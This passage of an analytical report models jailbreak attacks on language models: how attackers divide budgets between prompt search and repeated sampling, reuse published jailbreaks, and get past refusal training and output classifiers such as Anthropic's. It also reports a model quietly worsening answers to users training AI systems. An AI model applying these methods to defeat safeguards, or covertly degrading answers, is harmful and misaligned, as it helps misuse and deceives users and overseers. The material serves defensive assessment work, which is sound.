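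These results may conflict less than they seem to. Panfilov and colleagues tested mostly open models and gave every target the same safety instructions, which makes differences in ability easier to see. Commercial services have such different safeguards that those differences can outweigh any effect of ability. Even in the original study, four early Llama models were much harder to break than their test scores predicted, probably because Meta had trained them heavily for safety.

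The part of the finding about attackers looks more reliable. A deployed model stays the same until its developer updates it, while the open models that anyone can use to attack it keep improving. A price that FAR.AI measured in July can therefore fall by December even if the target hasn't changed. Running the attacks can still cost too much, though, and Franco gave up on one series against Fable 5.1 for that reason.

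Each attack in the study uses a judge to grade the target's answers and guide the next prompt. Panfilov and colleagues found that the choice of judge made no difference to success when they counted many attempts. If better feedback doesn't lead to more success, the attacker may be learning little from it as it searches, and its advantage may come from writing good prompts from the start.

### Reusing published jailbreaks

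Most attackers don't need to run a search, because other people have published the results of theirs. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 200 catalogued attacks and describes a system that turns research papers into working programs. The system is meant to let testers compare attacks fairly, but it also shows how easily a paper can become a working tool. FAR.AI estimates that a person could find the building blocks of some of its successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes with an ordinary web search.

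How well old jailbreaks work depends heavily on the target. Ready-made templates were the cheapest attack on the small models that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested, and combinations of public techniques broke Grok 4.5 for $58. Fixed disguises, many of them well known, almost never worked on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, measures how often a system responds safely to harmful requests, with and without widely known jailbreaks, and calls the drop the resilience gap. A system that falls from 95% safe answers to 75% has a gap of 20 points.

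Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it. A fix for one prompt does not necessarily block the technique behind it. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to fail because of such fixes, so they rewrote the prompts and kept only the underlying technique. The rewritten prompts often still worked on the weaker models.

A modeller can include reuse by adding the probability q that some published jailbreak still works:

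expected search time = time to check published jailbreaks + (1 − q) × time to find a new one.

AISI's two results suggest that the check takes 10 minutes and a new search takes 7 hours. If q is 50%, an expert needs 3 hours and 40 minutes on average. If the developer's fixes reduce q to 10%, the average rises to about 6.5 hours, even though a new jailbreak is no harder to find. For a hobbyist who can't carry out a new search, q is the chance of success, so the same fixes cut that chance from 50% to 10%.

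The value of q must change constantly as people publish new jailbreaks and developers block them. Running the same public attacks against one service every month, and adding new ones as they appear, would show how long a published jailbreak usually keeps working.

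## Working out the best split for each attacker

Every search step uses money or computing that could have gone to more attempts. On Llama 3.1 8B, 50 attempts after a 250-step search succeeded on 79% of requests, while 1,000 attempts without search succeeded on only 65%, but the search used far more computing. To tell which attacker used the budget better, we need to know how many attempts would use as much of the budget as one search step, and we need a rule for when to stop searching.

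### The budget problem

Beyer and colleagues treat an attack as a problem of dividing a fixed budget. The attacker chooses T, the number of search steps, and n, the number of answers to sample, to get the most harmful result the budget B allows. If all the sampling comes after the search and one sample is the unit of cost, the limit is

cT + n ≤ B,

where c is the cost of one search step. With c = 92 and B = 10,000, an attacker who takes 50 steps has 5,400 samples left.

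Most published attacks run a long search and then sample a single answer. In the standard gradient-based attack, generating that answer takes less than 0.01% of the compute. Best-of-N does no search and uses all its compute for sampling.

To study intermediate splits, the researchers reused the answers from their frozen-prompt test, which covered five search methods, four open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and 100 requests from HarmBench. They had saved many 256-token answers to the prompt from every search step, so they could calculate what any split would have achieved without running the attack again.

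A search step took 35 times as much computing as a sample when a second model did the rewriting, 92 times as much with the standard gradient-based method, and 392 times as much with a version guided by a judge's scores. Operation counts elsewhere in the paper imply slightly different ratios, such as 26 instead of 35, so these ratios are accurate to within about a third.

Given those computing requirements, shortening the search and taking 100 to 200 samples matched the harm of a standard single-answer attack with the least computing. In the best cases, this cut the computing about a hundredfold. With the same amount of computing, adding samples raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points. When the researchers aimed for more harmful answers, the best split was at or near 500 samples. That was the largest number they tried, so the true optimum may be higher.

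On Llama, the 250 search steps use as much compute as 23,000 samples. A power law through the plain-sampling results at 50 and 1,000 attempts reaches about 78% success at 23,000. Search followed by 50 samples reached 79%, so the search may have gained almost nothing over using the same compute for plain sampling. This estimate extends the curve 23-fold beyond the data and could easily be wrong by several points. It is much clearer that an attacker who has already run the search should sample more than one answer. Sampling another 49 raised success from 37% to 79% and added 0.2% to the compute.

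### How the number of samples changes safety rankings

Gemma 3 1B still ranks as safer than Llama 3.1 8B with one sample and less safe with 50 when the budgets are adjusted for model size. The adjustment is needed because each step and sample takes less computing on a smaller model. In that comparison, the gradient-based method succeeded on 25% of requests to Gemma and 32% to Llama with one sample, and on 73% and 65% with 50. Beyer and colleagues attribute the change in ranking to Gemma's tendency to give rare but severely harmful answers, which a single sample usually misses.

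Of the five attack methods, only the standard gradient-based one reversed the models' ranking between one sample and 50. With two of the others, the ranking was the same at both sample counts. With another, the models tied at one sample, and with the last, they tied at 50. A developer comparing two models therefore needs to vary both the number of samples and the attack method.

The ranking of attack methods can also change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to the text succeeded less often than a model trained to write jailbreaks when each had one attempt, but more often by 15 attempts.

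### The stopping rule

While p, the per-attempt success rate, is small, the chance of success is about 1 − e^(−pn). The best split is therefore the one with the largest product p × n. One more search step raises p by some proportion g and removes c samples from n, which lowers n by the proportion c/n. The step is worth taking if

g > c/n.

Calculus gives the same result. With n = B − cT, the product is largest where the derivative of log p + log(B − cT) is zero, which is where the proportional gain in p per step equals c/n.

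Suppose each search step uses as much of the budget as 92 samples. An attacker with 1,000 samples left should take a step only if it raises p by more than about 9%. With 100,000 samples left, a gain of 0.1% is enough, so search is more worthwhile with a larger budget. The required gain also rises during the search, because each step leaves fewer samples.

If an attacker uses one prompt for G different requests, with n samples for each, the budget is B = cT + Gn and the threshold falls to c/(Gn). An attacker with 1,000 samples for each of 100 requests therefore has the same threshold as one with 100,000 samples for a single request.

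### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented, except that each search step takes the place of 92 samples, a figure from the gradient-based method. Suppose p starts at 0.001% and doubles every 20 steps until it reaches 0.2%, 200 times its starting value. That is a gain of about 3.5% per step, so another step stops being worthwhile when 92/n reaches 3.5%, where n is the number of samples left. This happens at about 2,650 samples.

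| Attacker | Budget in samples | Search steps | Samples left | Success without search | Success with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| API abuser | 10,000 | 80 | 2,640 | 9.5% | 34% |
| Well-resourced group, one request | 1,000,000 | 153 | about 986,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Well-resourced group, 1,000 requests | 1,000,000 | 153 | about 986 per request | 1.0% per request | 86% per request |

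The hobbyist should not search. Two search steps would use 184 of the 200 samples, improve the prompt by about 7%, and cut the chance of success from 0.2% to 0.02%. If the hobbyist has 200 samples for each of several requests and one prompt works for all of them, search becomes worthwhile at 14 requests.

The API abuser gains most from the split on a single request. This attacker spends nearly three-quarters of the budget on search, which makes the prompt 16 times as likely to work and leaves about a quarter as many samples.

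The well-resourced group reaches the 200-fold limit after about 153 steps, using only 1.4% of its budget. For one request, the search makes almost no difference to the group's chance of success, because a million plain attempts would almost certainly work anyway. But if the group stops at the first success, the search reduces the effort needed. Plain sampling takes 100,000 attempts on average, while the plan requiring the least effort takes about 105 search steps followed by an average of 2,650 attempts, equivalent to about 12,300 attempts in total. With 1,000 requests to answer, the group needs the search, which raises the expected number of answers from 10 to about 860.

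The API abuser's result depends heavily on how much of the budget each search step uses and how fast the search improves the prompt. If a step used as much of the budget as 35 samples and improved the prompt just as fast, this attacker could reach the 200-fold limit and would almost certainly succeed. If a step used as much as 392 samples, the attacker should not search at all. If a step still used as much as 92 samples but p took 40 steps to double, the best split would raise the chance of success only from 9.5% to 12%.

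Real searches on small models have raised success rates more slowly than the invented one. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gradient-based method raised the single-attempt success rate from 22% to 37% between steps 5 and 250, a compound growth rate of about 0.2% per step. By the rule, another step is worthwhile only while the attacker has more than about 43,000 samples left. On Llama 2 7B with deeper refusal training, the share of requests broken within 50 attempts rose from 4% to 52%, or about 1% per step, which lowers the threshold to about 9,000 samples. These rates are averages over many requests, so the thresholds are approximate, but they help to explain why the measured optimum was so heavily weighted towards sampling.

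### The cost of checking answers

An attacker has to find the harmful answer among the samples, but Beyer and colleagues leave that work out of their budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues include the judge's computation, which can exceed the computation needed to generate the sample. A judge with 13 billion parameters needs about 6.7 × 10¹² operations to read a 256-token answer, while Llama 3.1 8B needs 3.8 × 10¹² to write one, so checking an answer takes about 1.75 times as much computation as generating it.

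If checking answers uses the same budget, it reduces the number of answers in the same proportion whether or not the attacker searches. The API abuser's best choice is still 80 search steps, but success falls to 14% with search and 3.6% without. This assumes that the search doesn't require checking answers. If the method judges an answer at every step, each step also uses more of the budget.

The best split does change when checking is limited separately from sampling. Suppose the API abuser can pay for 10,000 samples but has time to read only 500 answers, which takes about four hours at 30 seconds each. Samples beyond those 500 are useless, so the rest of the budget should go to search. It is enough for 103 search steps, which give a 16% chance of success, compared with 0.5% for reading 500 answers from the original prompt. An attacker with little reading time therefore has more reason to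 search than one with the same computing budget and no such limit.

An automatic judge saves reading time but raises false alarms. The judge that Timm and colleagues used wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers. At that rate, the API abuser would get about 61 false alarms among 2,640 answers after the search, with 0.42 genuine successes expected. Without the search, the abuser would get about 230 false alarms among 10,000 answers, with 0.1 genuine successes expected. There would probably be fewer false alarms in practice because plain refusals are easy to recognise, but someone would still have to pick out the rare genuine success.

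Sampling may also appear to work only because it gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. To check, Beyer and colleagues had two people grade 400 answers that the judge had flagged. The flag was right for 59% of answers from single-answer attacks, and for 54% of answers that were the only ones flagged among many samples. Correcting for these errors lowered the success rate within 50 samples only slightly, from 73% to 70% on Gemma and from 65% to 62% on Llama, because most broken requests had several flagged answers. The models still swapped places after the correction. The corrected single-answer figures imply that 79% of flags were right, rather than the reported 59%, so one of those two numbers is probably a misprint.

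### When the attacker does not know p

The stopping rule assumes that the attacker knows p and how fast it is rising. In practice, each failure is also evidence that p is low. Feng and colleagues describe this with the Beta distribution that they use for differences between requests. If a request's success rate comes from a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, then after n failures in a row its expected value is

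α / (α + β + n).

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, an attacker expects p to be 9% before the first attempt, 0.4% after 100 failures and 0.04% after 1,000. Further samples look less and less worthwhile, even though the model has not changed.

Fifty plain attempts took about half as much computing as one gradient-based step, and they broke 46% of the requests to Llama 3.1 8B. An attacker can therefore sample a little first and search only on the requests that remain. Beyer and colleagues tested only schedules fixed in advance, and they suggest choosing between search and sampling during the attack. Their results probably understate what a flexible attacker could achieve with the same computing.

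It is much harder to tell whether a search is working. Estimating p reasonably well takes about ten successes, or about a million attempts when p is 0.001%. None of the three attackers could make enough attempts to check whether such a low rate had doubled. They would have to rely on indirect signs, such as fewer refusals, and would often stop searching too early or too late.

Measuring how often a jailbreak works takes many attempts, even if it usually succeeds. Timm and colleagues calculate that it takes 103 attempts to reliably distinguish a 75% success rate from an 85% one. Halving that margin would require about four times as many. The short first check in their cost model avoids most of this expense. For Grok 4.5, the median cost across the five domains was $925 without a first check, $164 with a check of eight attempts and $323 with a check of 30. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were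 about $3,300, $393 and $979. Assessors who assume that attackers test every candidate thoroughly will therefore overestimate the cost several times over.

### Reusing a known jailbreak

A published jailbreak gives the attacker a better starting prompt without any search. Suppose it raises p from 0.001% to 0.1% in the invented example. The hobbyist's chance of success with 200 samples rises from 0.2% to 18%, about half of what the API abuser achieved with a budget 50 times as large. With the same jailbreak, the API abuser would almost certainly succeed without searching.

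The attacker may still have to find out which known jailbreak works. Trying 20 of them on each of 100 requests takes 2,000 attempts, ten times the hobbyist's budget. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) treats this as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The attacker shifts attempts towards the jailbreaks that have succeeded so far. This consistently worked better than a baseline that treated all known jailbreaks alike.

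A simpler plan is to test every jailbreak on a few requests and then use only the best one, but the first requests can be unrepresentative. On Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers deliberately chose an order of requests that made an inferior jailbreak look best, so their result shows that the plan can fail but not how often it would.

Learning which jailbreak works is a form of search, although each step takes only one attempt. An attacker model that assigns the hobbyist no search effort because gradient-based steps are too expensive would leave out this option.

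### Several answers per variant

The example also treats all samples as equally expensive, although a further answer to the same variant takes less computing than an answer to a new one. Biroli writes the cost of N variants with M answers each as

N × (r + M),

where r is the cost of processing a variant, measured in answers. If r is zero, one answer per variant is best. For Qwen2.5 3B, the best number is 1.3 when r = 0.1, 4.3 when r = 1, and 9.1 when r = 4. The operation counts from Beyer and colleagues put r between about 0.6 and 3.2 for their prompts, which would suggest roughly three to eight answers per variant.

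The saving is modest. By Biroli's formulas, taking four answers per variant at r = 1 helps as much as having about 37% more computing and taking one answer per variant. Sampling becomes more efficient with or without search, so the best number of search steps stays the same. The exact optimum is uncertain because the fit relies on Granite, the judge whose flags were mostly false alarms. On a service that limits or charges for each answer and gives no discount for a repeated prompt, r is effectively zero and the saving disappears.

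### Large guarded services

Some evidence suggests that sampling also helps against larger models. Beyer and colleagues tried two of their five methods on Llama 3.1 70B, and extra samples again produced more harm for the same amount of compute. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that success rose with the number of queries both for a best-of-N attacker and for one that refined its attacks. In those tests, the attackers were trying to make a model disobey its system or developer instructions rather than give them dangerous information.

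The price ratios transfer much less well. Outsiders don't know how many operations a commercial model uses, as *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out, and attackers may reach query limits long before they run out of computing power. *Fair ASR* therefore counts calls to the target model and tracks calls to the attacker's own model separately.

Search may be quite cheap for an attacker who pays commercial prices. Rewriting a prompt with a second model took about 10¹⁴ operations, or one second on a processor that performs 100 trillion operations a second. If that processor rents for $2 an hour, the rewrite costs about a twentieth of a cent. Suppose an attempt on the guarded model costs one cent and the attacker makes one after each rewrite. Then c is about 1.05 instead of 35. With 200 samples left, a rewrite is worthwhile if it raises p by about 0.5%. At c = 35, it would have to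 raise p by 17.5%.

Steps that take little compute are useful only if they improve the prompt, and on the small models rewriting improved it less than the gradient-based method did. No single split is likely to suit every service, because the results also vary between targets when He and colleagues count calls. On Llama 3.1 8B, a tree search broke 60.5% of requests within five calls and Best-of-N broke 43.5%, but by 100 calls Best-of-N led by 96% to 91.5%. At 100 calls, the tree search led by 85% to 54.5% on GPT-4o, but Best-of-N led on two open OpenAI models, by 92% to 58% and 71% to 22.5%.

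Plain repetition seems nearly useless against the strongest services. Timm and colleagues sent each of 360 dangerous requests ten times without using a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none. Fable's service rejected every request before the model began to answer, so repeating a request never gave the attacker another sample from the model. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 31% of HarmBench requests within ten plain attempts, although those requests were generally less dangerous.

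Sampling heavily therefore makes sense once the attacker has a prompt that sometimes works. Against a large guarded service, that first prompt, whether from search, skill or someone else's publication, may help far more than any number of repeated samples.

### When the rule fails

The rule applies to one step at a time, so it can mislead when progress is uneven. Suppose the invented search makes no progress for 50 steps and then doubles p every 20 steps. An API abuser who gets through the first 50 steps has 5,400 samples left and, following the rule, continues to step 80. The final chance of success is 7%, lower than the 9.5% from never searching. With 100,000 samples, the same search would be well worth doing despite the slow start, but an attacker following the rule would have stopped at the first step.

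A test of the whole search avoids this error. If T steps multiply p by a factor F, the search pays when

F × (B − cT) > B.

To be worthwhile, a search that uses half the budget must raise p at least twofold, and one that uses 90% must raise it at least tenfold. An assessor can spot uneven progress by measuring success with several prompts saved during the search, not just the first and last.

The rule also fails when p is not small. It counts an increase from 40% to 80% as a doubling, even though an attacker with 20 samples was already almost certain to succeed at 40%. If the tester allows many samples, success then barely changes between saved prompts, though it may still rise on single attempts.

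A different error arises when requests vary in difficulty. Using an average p can lead the attacker to run a long search when half the requests need no search and the others are nearly hopeless. The success rate then rises quickly over the first samples and levels off well below the basic formula's prediction. Fitting the rule to each group separately, after a short round of plain sampling, gives a better estimate.

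An attacker also wastes samples by repeatedly trying a prompt that can never work on a given request. A long run of failures on one prompt while other prompts succeed on the same request is a sign of this.

Finally, the rule assumes that every attempt uses the same share of the budget. If a service bans accounts after repeated failures, later attempts use more of it, which favours search. A tester can check for all these problems with the rule by holding the total budget fixed, varying the share spent on search, and plotting the success rate. If the best result lies at the largest number of samples tested, as it did at 500 for Beyer and colleagues, the tester has not yet found the best split.

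## How refusal training and output monitoring change the split

A developer can lower p, the per-attempt success rate, by training the model to refuse more often or by adding a monitor that blocks harmful answers. Without a monitor, p = r × c, where r is the share of attempts that get past refusal and c is the share of those answers that are good enough. With one, it becomes

p = r × c × m,

where m is the miss rate, the share of harmful answers that the monitor fails to block. Refusal training lowers r, and monitoring lowers m.

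If a defence divides a small p by the same number for every prompt and every request, the attacker succeeds less often, but the best split of a fixed budget between search and sampling stays the same. The stopping rule depends only on proportional gains, so a constant factor cancels out. Most defences work better on some requests or prompts than on others, and this changes the split.

### Easy and hard requests after refusal training

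Biroli measured this unevenness on Qwen2.5 7B before and after instruction training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. The barrier of a request is −log(p), so a higher barrier means a safer request. Training raised the mean barrier from 0.72 to 4.40, which cut the typical success rate from 49% to 1.2%. It also raised the spread of barriers across requests (the standard deviation) from 0.32 to 1.76. With a bell curve of barriers, these values give:

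| | Easy request (1 in 40 is easier) | Typical request | Hard request (1 in 40 is harder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91% | 49% | 26% |
| After training | 39% | 1.2% | 0.04% |

The success rate fell by a factor of about 2 at the easy end, 40 in the middle and nearly 700 at the hard end.

Such a comparison is fair only if both versions faced the same attack. In Biroli's attack, halving the strength of the random noise raised the mean barrier on the smaller Qwen2.5 3B from about 3.0 to 6.8. Both runs on the 7B model used the same noise strength. They differed in size, with 100 requests before training and 400 after, but the statistical errors on the two means (0.03 and 0.10) are far too small to explain the difference between them.

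The absolute values are less reliable because they come from Granite, the judge that raised many false alarms. With the stricter HarmBench judge, the trained model's mean barrier was 6.07.

To see what the unevenness does, compare the trained model with an invented one that has the same mean barrier but keeps the old spread of 0.32, as if training had lowered p about equally everywhere. The share of requests broken would be:

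| Attempts per request | Before training | After training (uneven) | Invented model (even) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 5% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 99% | 24% | 12% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 70% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 93% | over 99.9% |

Up to about 65 attempts, the uneven model is easier to break. After that it is harder, because its hardest requests still fail. Biroli therefore suggests that a developer facing attackers with large budgets may prefer a wide spread in difficulty, even though it leaves a few requests easy. This tradeoff is bad if the easy requests include dangerous ones, so a developer would need to check which requests are easy.

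Training can also affect how much an attacker gains from a better prompt. In Biroli's model, a better variant lowers the barrier V but leaves A, the request's own barrier, unchanged. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, nearly all the protection is in A. For a typical request, a typical variant succeeds about 5% of the time and the best possible variant about 7%, so looking for a better variant gains almost nothing. On Llama 3.1 8B, the protection is mostly in V, and finding the best variant raises the success rate about 140-fold, from 0.4% to 63%. These limits apply to random noise, and a prompt that changes the meaning of the request might also lower A.

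Google and Meta used different training methods, but two models are too few to show that the methods caused the difference.

### Tougher training and reasoning

Extra training can protect a model against search or leave it vulnerable, as two hardened models in the frozen-prompt test of Beyer and colleagues show. A long search made Llama 2 7B with deeper refusal training far easier to break, but helped little against Llama 3 8B with a different added defence. The deeper refusal training mainly stopped attackers who sampled, while the other defence resisted both sampling and search, at least with that search method.

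Many current models also write out their reasoning before answering, which probably lowers r. According to Timm and colleagues, more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, because the model has more chance to notice a trick and a monitor can check the reasoning. They did not run the same model at different reasoning levels, so they have no figure for the effect. Running one set of jailbreaks at every level a model offers would measure it.

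Reasoning also makes sampling more expensive for attackers who pay for their own queries. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, the attacker gets about a fifth as many answers for the same money.

### Two ways for a monitor to miss

Suppose p is 1% without a monitor, so an attacker has an even chance of at least one success in 69 attempts. The developer then adds a filter that misses 1% of harmful answers. How many more attempts the attacker needs depends on how those misses are distributed.

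If every harmful answer has the same 1% chance of getting past the filter, p falls to 0.01%, and the attacker needs about 6,900 attempts for an even chance of success. Sampling still works but takes 100 times as many attempts. If the filter instead misses all harmful answers to a fixed 1% of requests and catches all the rest, the attacker still needs only about 69 attempts on those requests but has no chance on the others.

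| Attempts per request | Requests broken, independent misses | Requests broken, misses on a fixed 1% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 1.0% |

A tester who makes one attempt per request can't tell these filters apart.

With fixed misses, an attacker whose request the filter catches can only search for a wording that it misses. Such a wording, if one exists, restores p to 1%. Even if misses were independent to begin with, a wording that the filter always missed would raise p a hundredfold, so the search would be worthwhile even if it took almost 99% of the budget.

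Misses should cluster by prompt because of how filters work. A filter that checks only the prompt should give the same prompt the same score every time, so resending a blocked prompt gets it blocked again. A filter that checks answers sees new text on each attempt, but answers to the same prompt tend to be similar.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of such filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe two, one for prompts and one for answers. The researchers start with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content to allow or block. A model without refusal training writes example questions and answers for each rule, and other programs translate, paraphrase and disguise them or turn them into new attacks. The researchers train both classifiers on this material and on harmless text. The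 output classifier updates its score with every token the model writes and stops the answer if the score gets too high.

For the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, one that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 per jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, working an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports got the model to answer all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype they tested refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial service.

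One report initially appeared to succeed because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the output, so m also depends on how a developer installs the filter.

A later version, trained to block chemical weapons material, was practical to run. It made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and use 23.7% more computing. Automatically generated attacks, including kinds left out of the training data, succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with refusal training alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers, which puts m below about 6%.

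The researchers also replayed a sample of the human testers' prompts with parts of the defence switched off. A model with no safeguards gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, refusal training reduced this to 14%, the input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. This comparison understates the effect of refusal training, because the testers had written their prompts to get past the classifiers. They often did this by making a question sound harmless, and models are unlikely to refuse such questions.

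*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in later testing, attackers got past these filters with text that looked harmless unless the question and answer were read together. The team replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads both. This took more computing, so they put a smaller classifier in front to pick out suspicious exchanges. In the final version, a probe does this first check. The probe is a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no work. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

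Testers looked for high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning jailbreaks that got more than five of eight weapons questions answered in at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | Computing, relative to the earlier design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
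| Two-stage classifier | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is clear, but the gain in security is less certain. If the final system were no more secure than the earlier design, testers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The rewards, questions and guarded models also changed between tests. Across the three newer systems, testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence that reading questions and answers together helps.

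The person who found the final system's one vulnerability needed 30 hours, but the testers spent about 1,736 hours in total. At $100 an hour, counting the failed searches raises the labour cost from $3,000 to about $174,000.

These results come mostly from people working for a bounty. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

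Getting past a monitor can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a hard science test under two attacks that scatter the request and disguise the answer. Its score fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and 49% with the other. An attacker who raises m in this way therefore lowers c, and has to take more samples or check answers more carefully. However, AISI's universal jailbreaks kept nearly all of the model's accuracy.

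### Where the misses fall

The evidence suggests that misses cluster on certain requests but aren't limited to a fixed list. In the 2025 test, every question had some wording that worked, but only four reports included a good enough answer to the most resistant question, compared with more than 30 for the least resistant.

They depended on the type of attack too. The best reports to Sharma and colleagues mostly reworded questions to sound harmless or drew out very long answers, which could score well because of their length. No well-known universal jailbreaks were among the successes. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* found a similar pattern in other companies' models. Their defences were strongest against literally harmful wording and weaker when an attacker disguised the intent or manipulated the form of the answer.

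Filters also tend to miss the same harmful answers. If two filters each miss 1% of harmful answers independently, only one in 10,000 gets past both, but if they miss the same ones, the second filter adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from two classifiers agreed more closely than scores from a classifier and a probe, and that combining a classifier with a probe stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. A developer therefore gains more from adding a different kind of filter than from adding another of the same kind.

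A good monitor therefore reduces the success of plain repetition most, leaving search as the main way to get past it. This is consistent with the test in which ten plain repetitions of each dangerous request all failed against Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could measure how success rates cluster by resending a sample of jailbreak prompts 100 times each and publishing how many prompts never, sometimes or always succeeded.

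### Patching one technique on Claude Fable 5

Developers also lower m by retraining a filter on a reported jailbreak, as Anthropic did in June 2026. It had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and Amazon researchers then found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

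Anthropic trained a new classifier to catch the reported behaviour. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

That figure covers only one technique, and a rewritten version of it might get through more often. Anthropic also doesn't say how many attempts it made or whether the ones that got through did so at random. If they did and the answers were useful, a 99% block rate would still give an attacker whose attempts would otherwise always work an even chance of at least one success in 69 attempts. If they all came from a few wordings, an attacker who found one of those could use it every time.

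The leak may have been minor. Anthropic reports that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. It says the request was a borderline case within its "safety margin", a band of requests that are probably harmless but that its classifiers block as a precaution. With a wide margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the filter reaches only low-risk material and has to search further for anything dangerous. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, though it says government testers also judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

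Patches mainly affect people who reuse jailbreaks, and they depend on someone reporting the jailbreak to the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to make these reports. Anthropic opened a reporting programme for Fable 5 when it restored the model.

### FAR.AI's minimum standard

Developers could also block known techniques before anyone reports them. Under FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which Timm and colleagues published in July 2026 with their jailbreak prices, no known or easily discovered combination of 67 common techniques should reliably get a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet the standard, judged by the 75% threshold that the researchers used for universal jailbreaks.

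The researchers call this a floor because a model that passes may still be insecure. Failing means that a model lacks defences other companies already use. They recommend separate filters for inputs and outputs, along with monitors for the model's reasoning and internal signals. Protection in one domain doesn't guarantee it in others. An expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was about as weak as Grok 4.3, or weaker, in the other four domains.

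The standard covers reuse and a little search but no adaptive attacks, and its 75% threshold makes it a weak test of resistance to sampling. A jailbreak that worked 5% of the time on every request would not count as a failure, yet an attacker who tried it 14 times on any request would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. A version that accounted for sampling would also limit the chance of success within, say, 100 attempts.

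*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models.

### The cost to legitimate users

FAR.AI's test requests are all harmful, so a model that refused everything would pass. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that avoids this problem by also counting answers to harmless requests, though it gives more weight to refusals of harmful ones. The firm tests commercial models through their makers' own services and runs open models without filters, since an attacker with a copy of an open model can leave the monitor out.

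A refusal rate averaged over all traffic doesn't show which users are refused most often. The final Anthropic system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, but people who work in chemistry or biology are much more likely to run into such a filter. In May 2026, *RefusalBench* sent the same biology research prompts to 19 leading models, and their refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Almost all of the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same safety-policy code, which suggests they came more from the service around the model than from its training. Three models failed to refuse even the prompts they should have refused.

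Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because it judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* used the question "What is protein?" to illustrate how strict the filters were. When a filter fires, the service passes the question to a weaker model. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, which cut these biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional biologists and drug developers can't yet rely on Fable 5. The June patch also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

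Hiding a filter can make search harder, because an attacker who sees a refusal knows that the prompt failed, but one who gets a quietly worsened answer may not. At launch, Anthropic's Fable 5 quietly worsened its answers to people asking for help with training advanced language models. Honest users couldn't tell either, and many objected. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible (Fortune, 2026), so attackers can now also see when they have failed.

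### How each attacker responds

The invented search from the last section, in which p started at 0.001% and doubled every 20 steps, shows how a filter affects the three attackers. Suppose the developer adds one that independently misses 1% of harmful answers:

| Attacker | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
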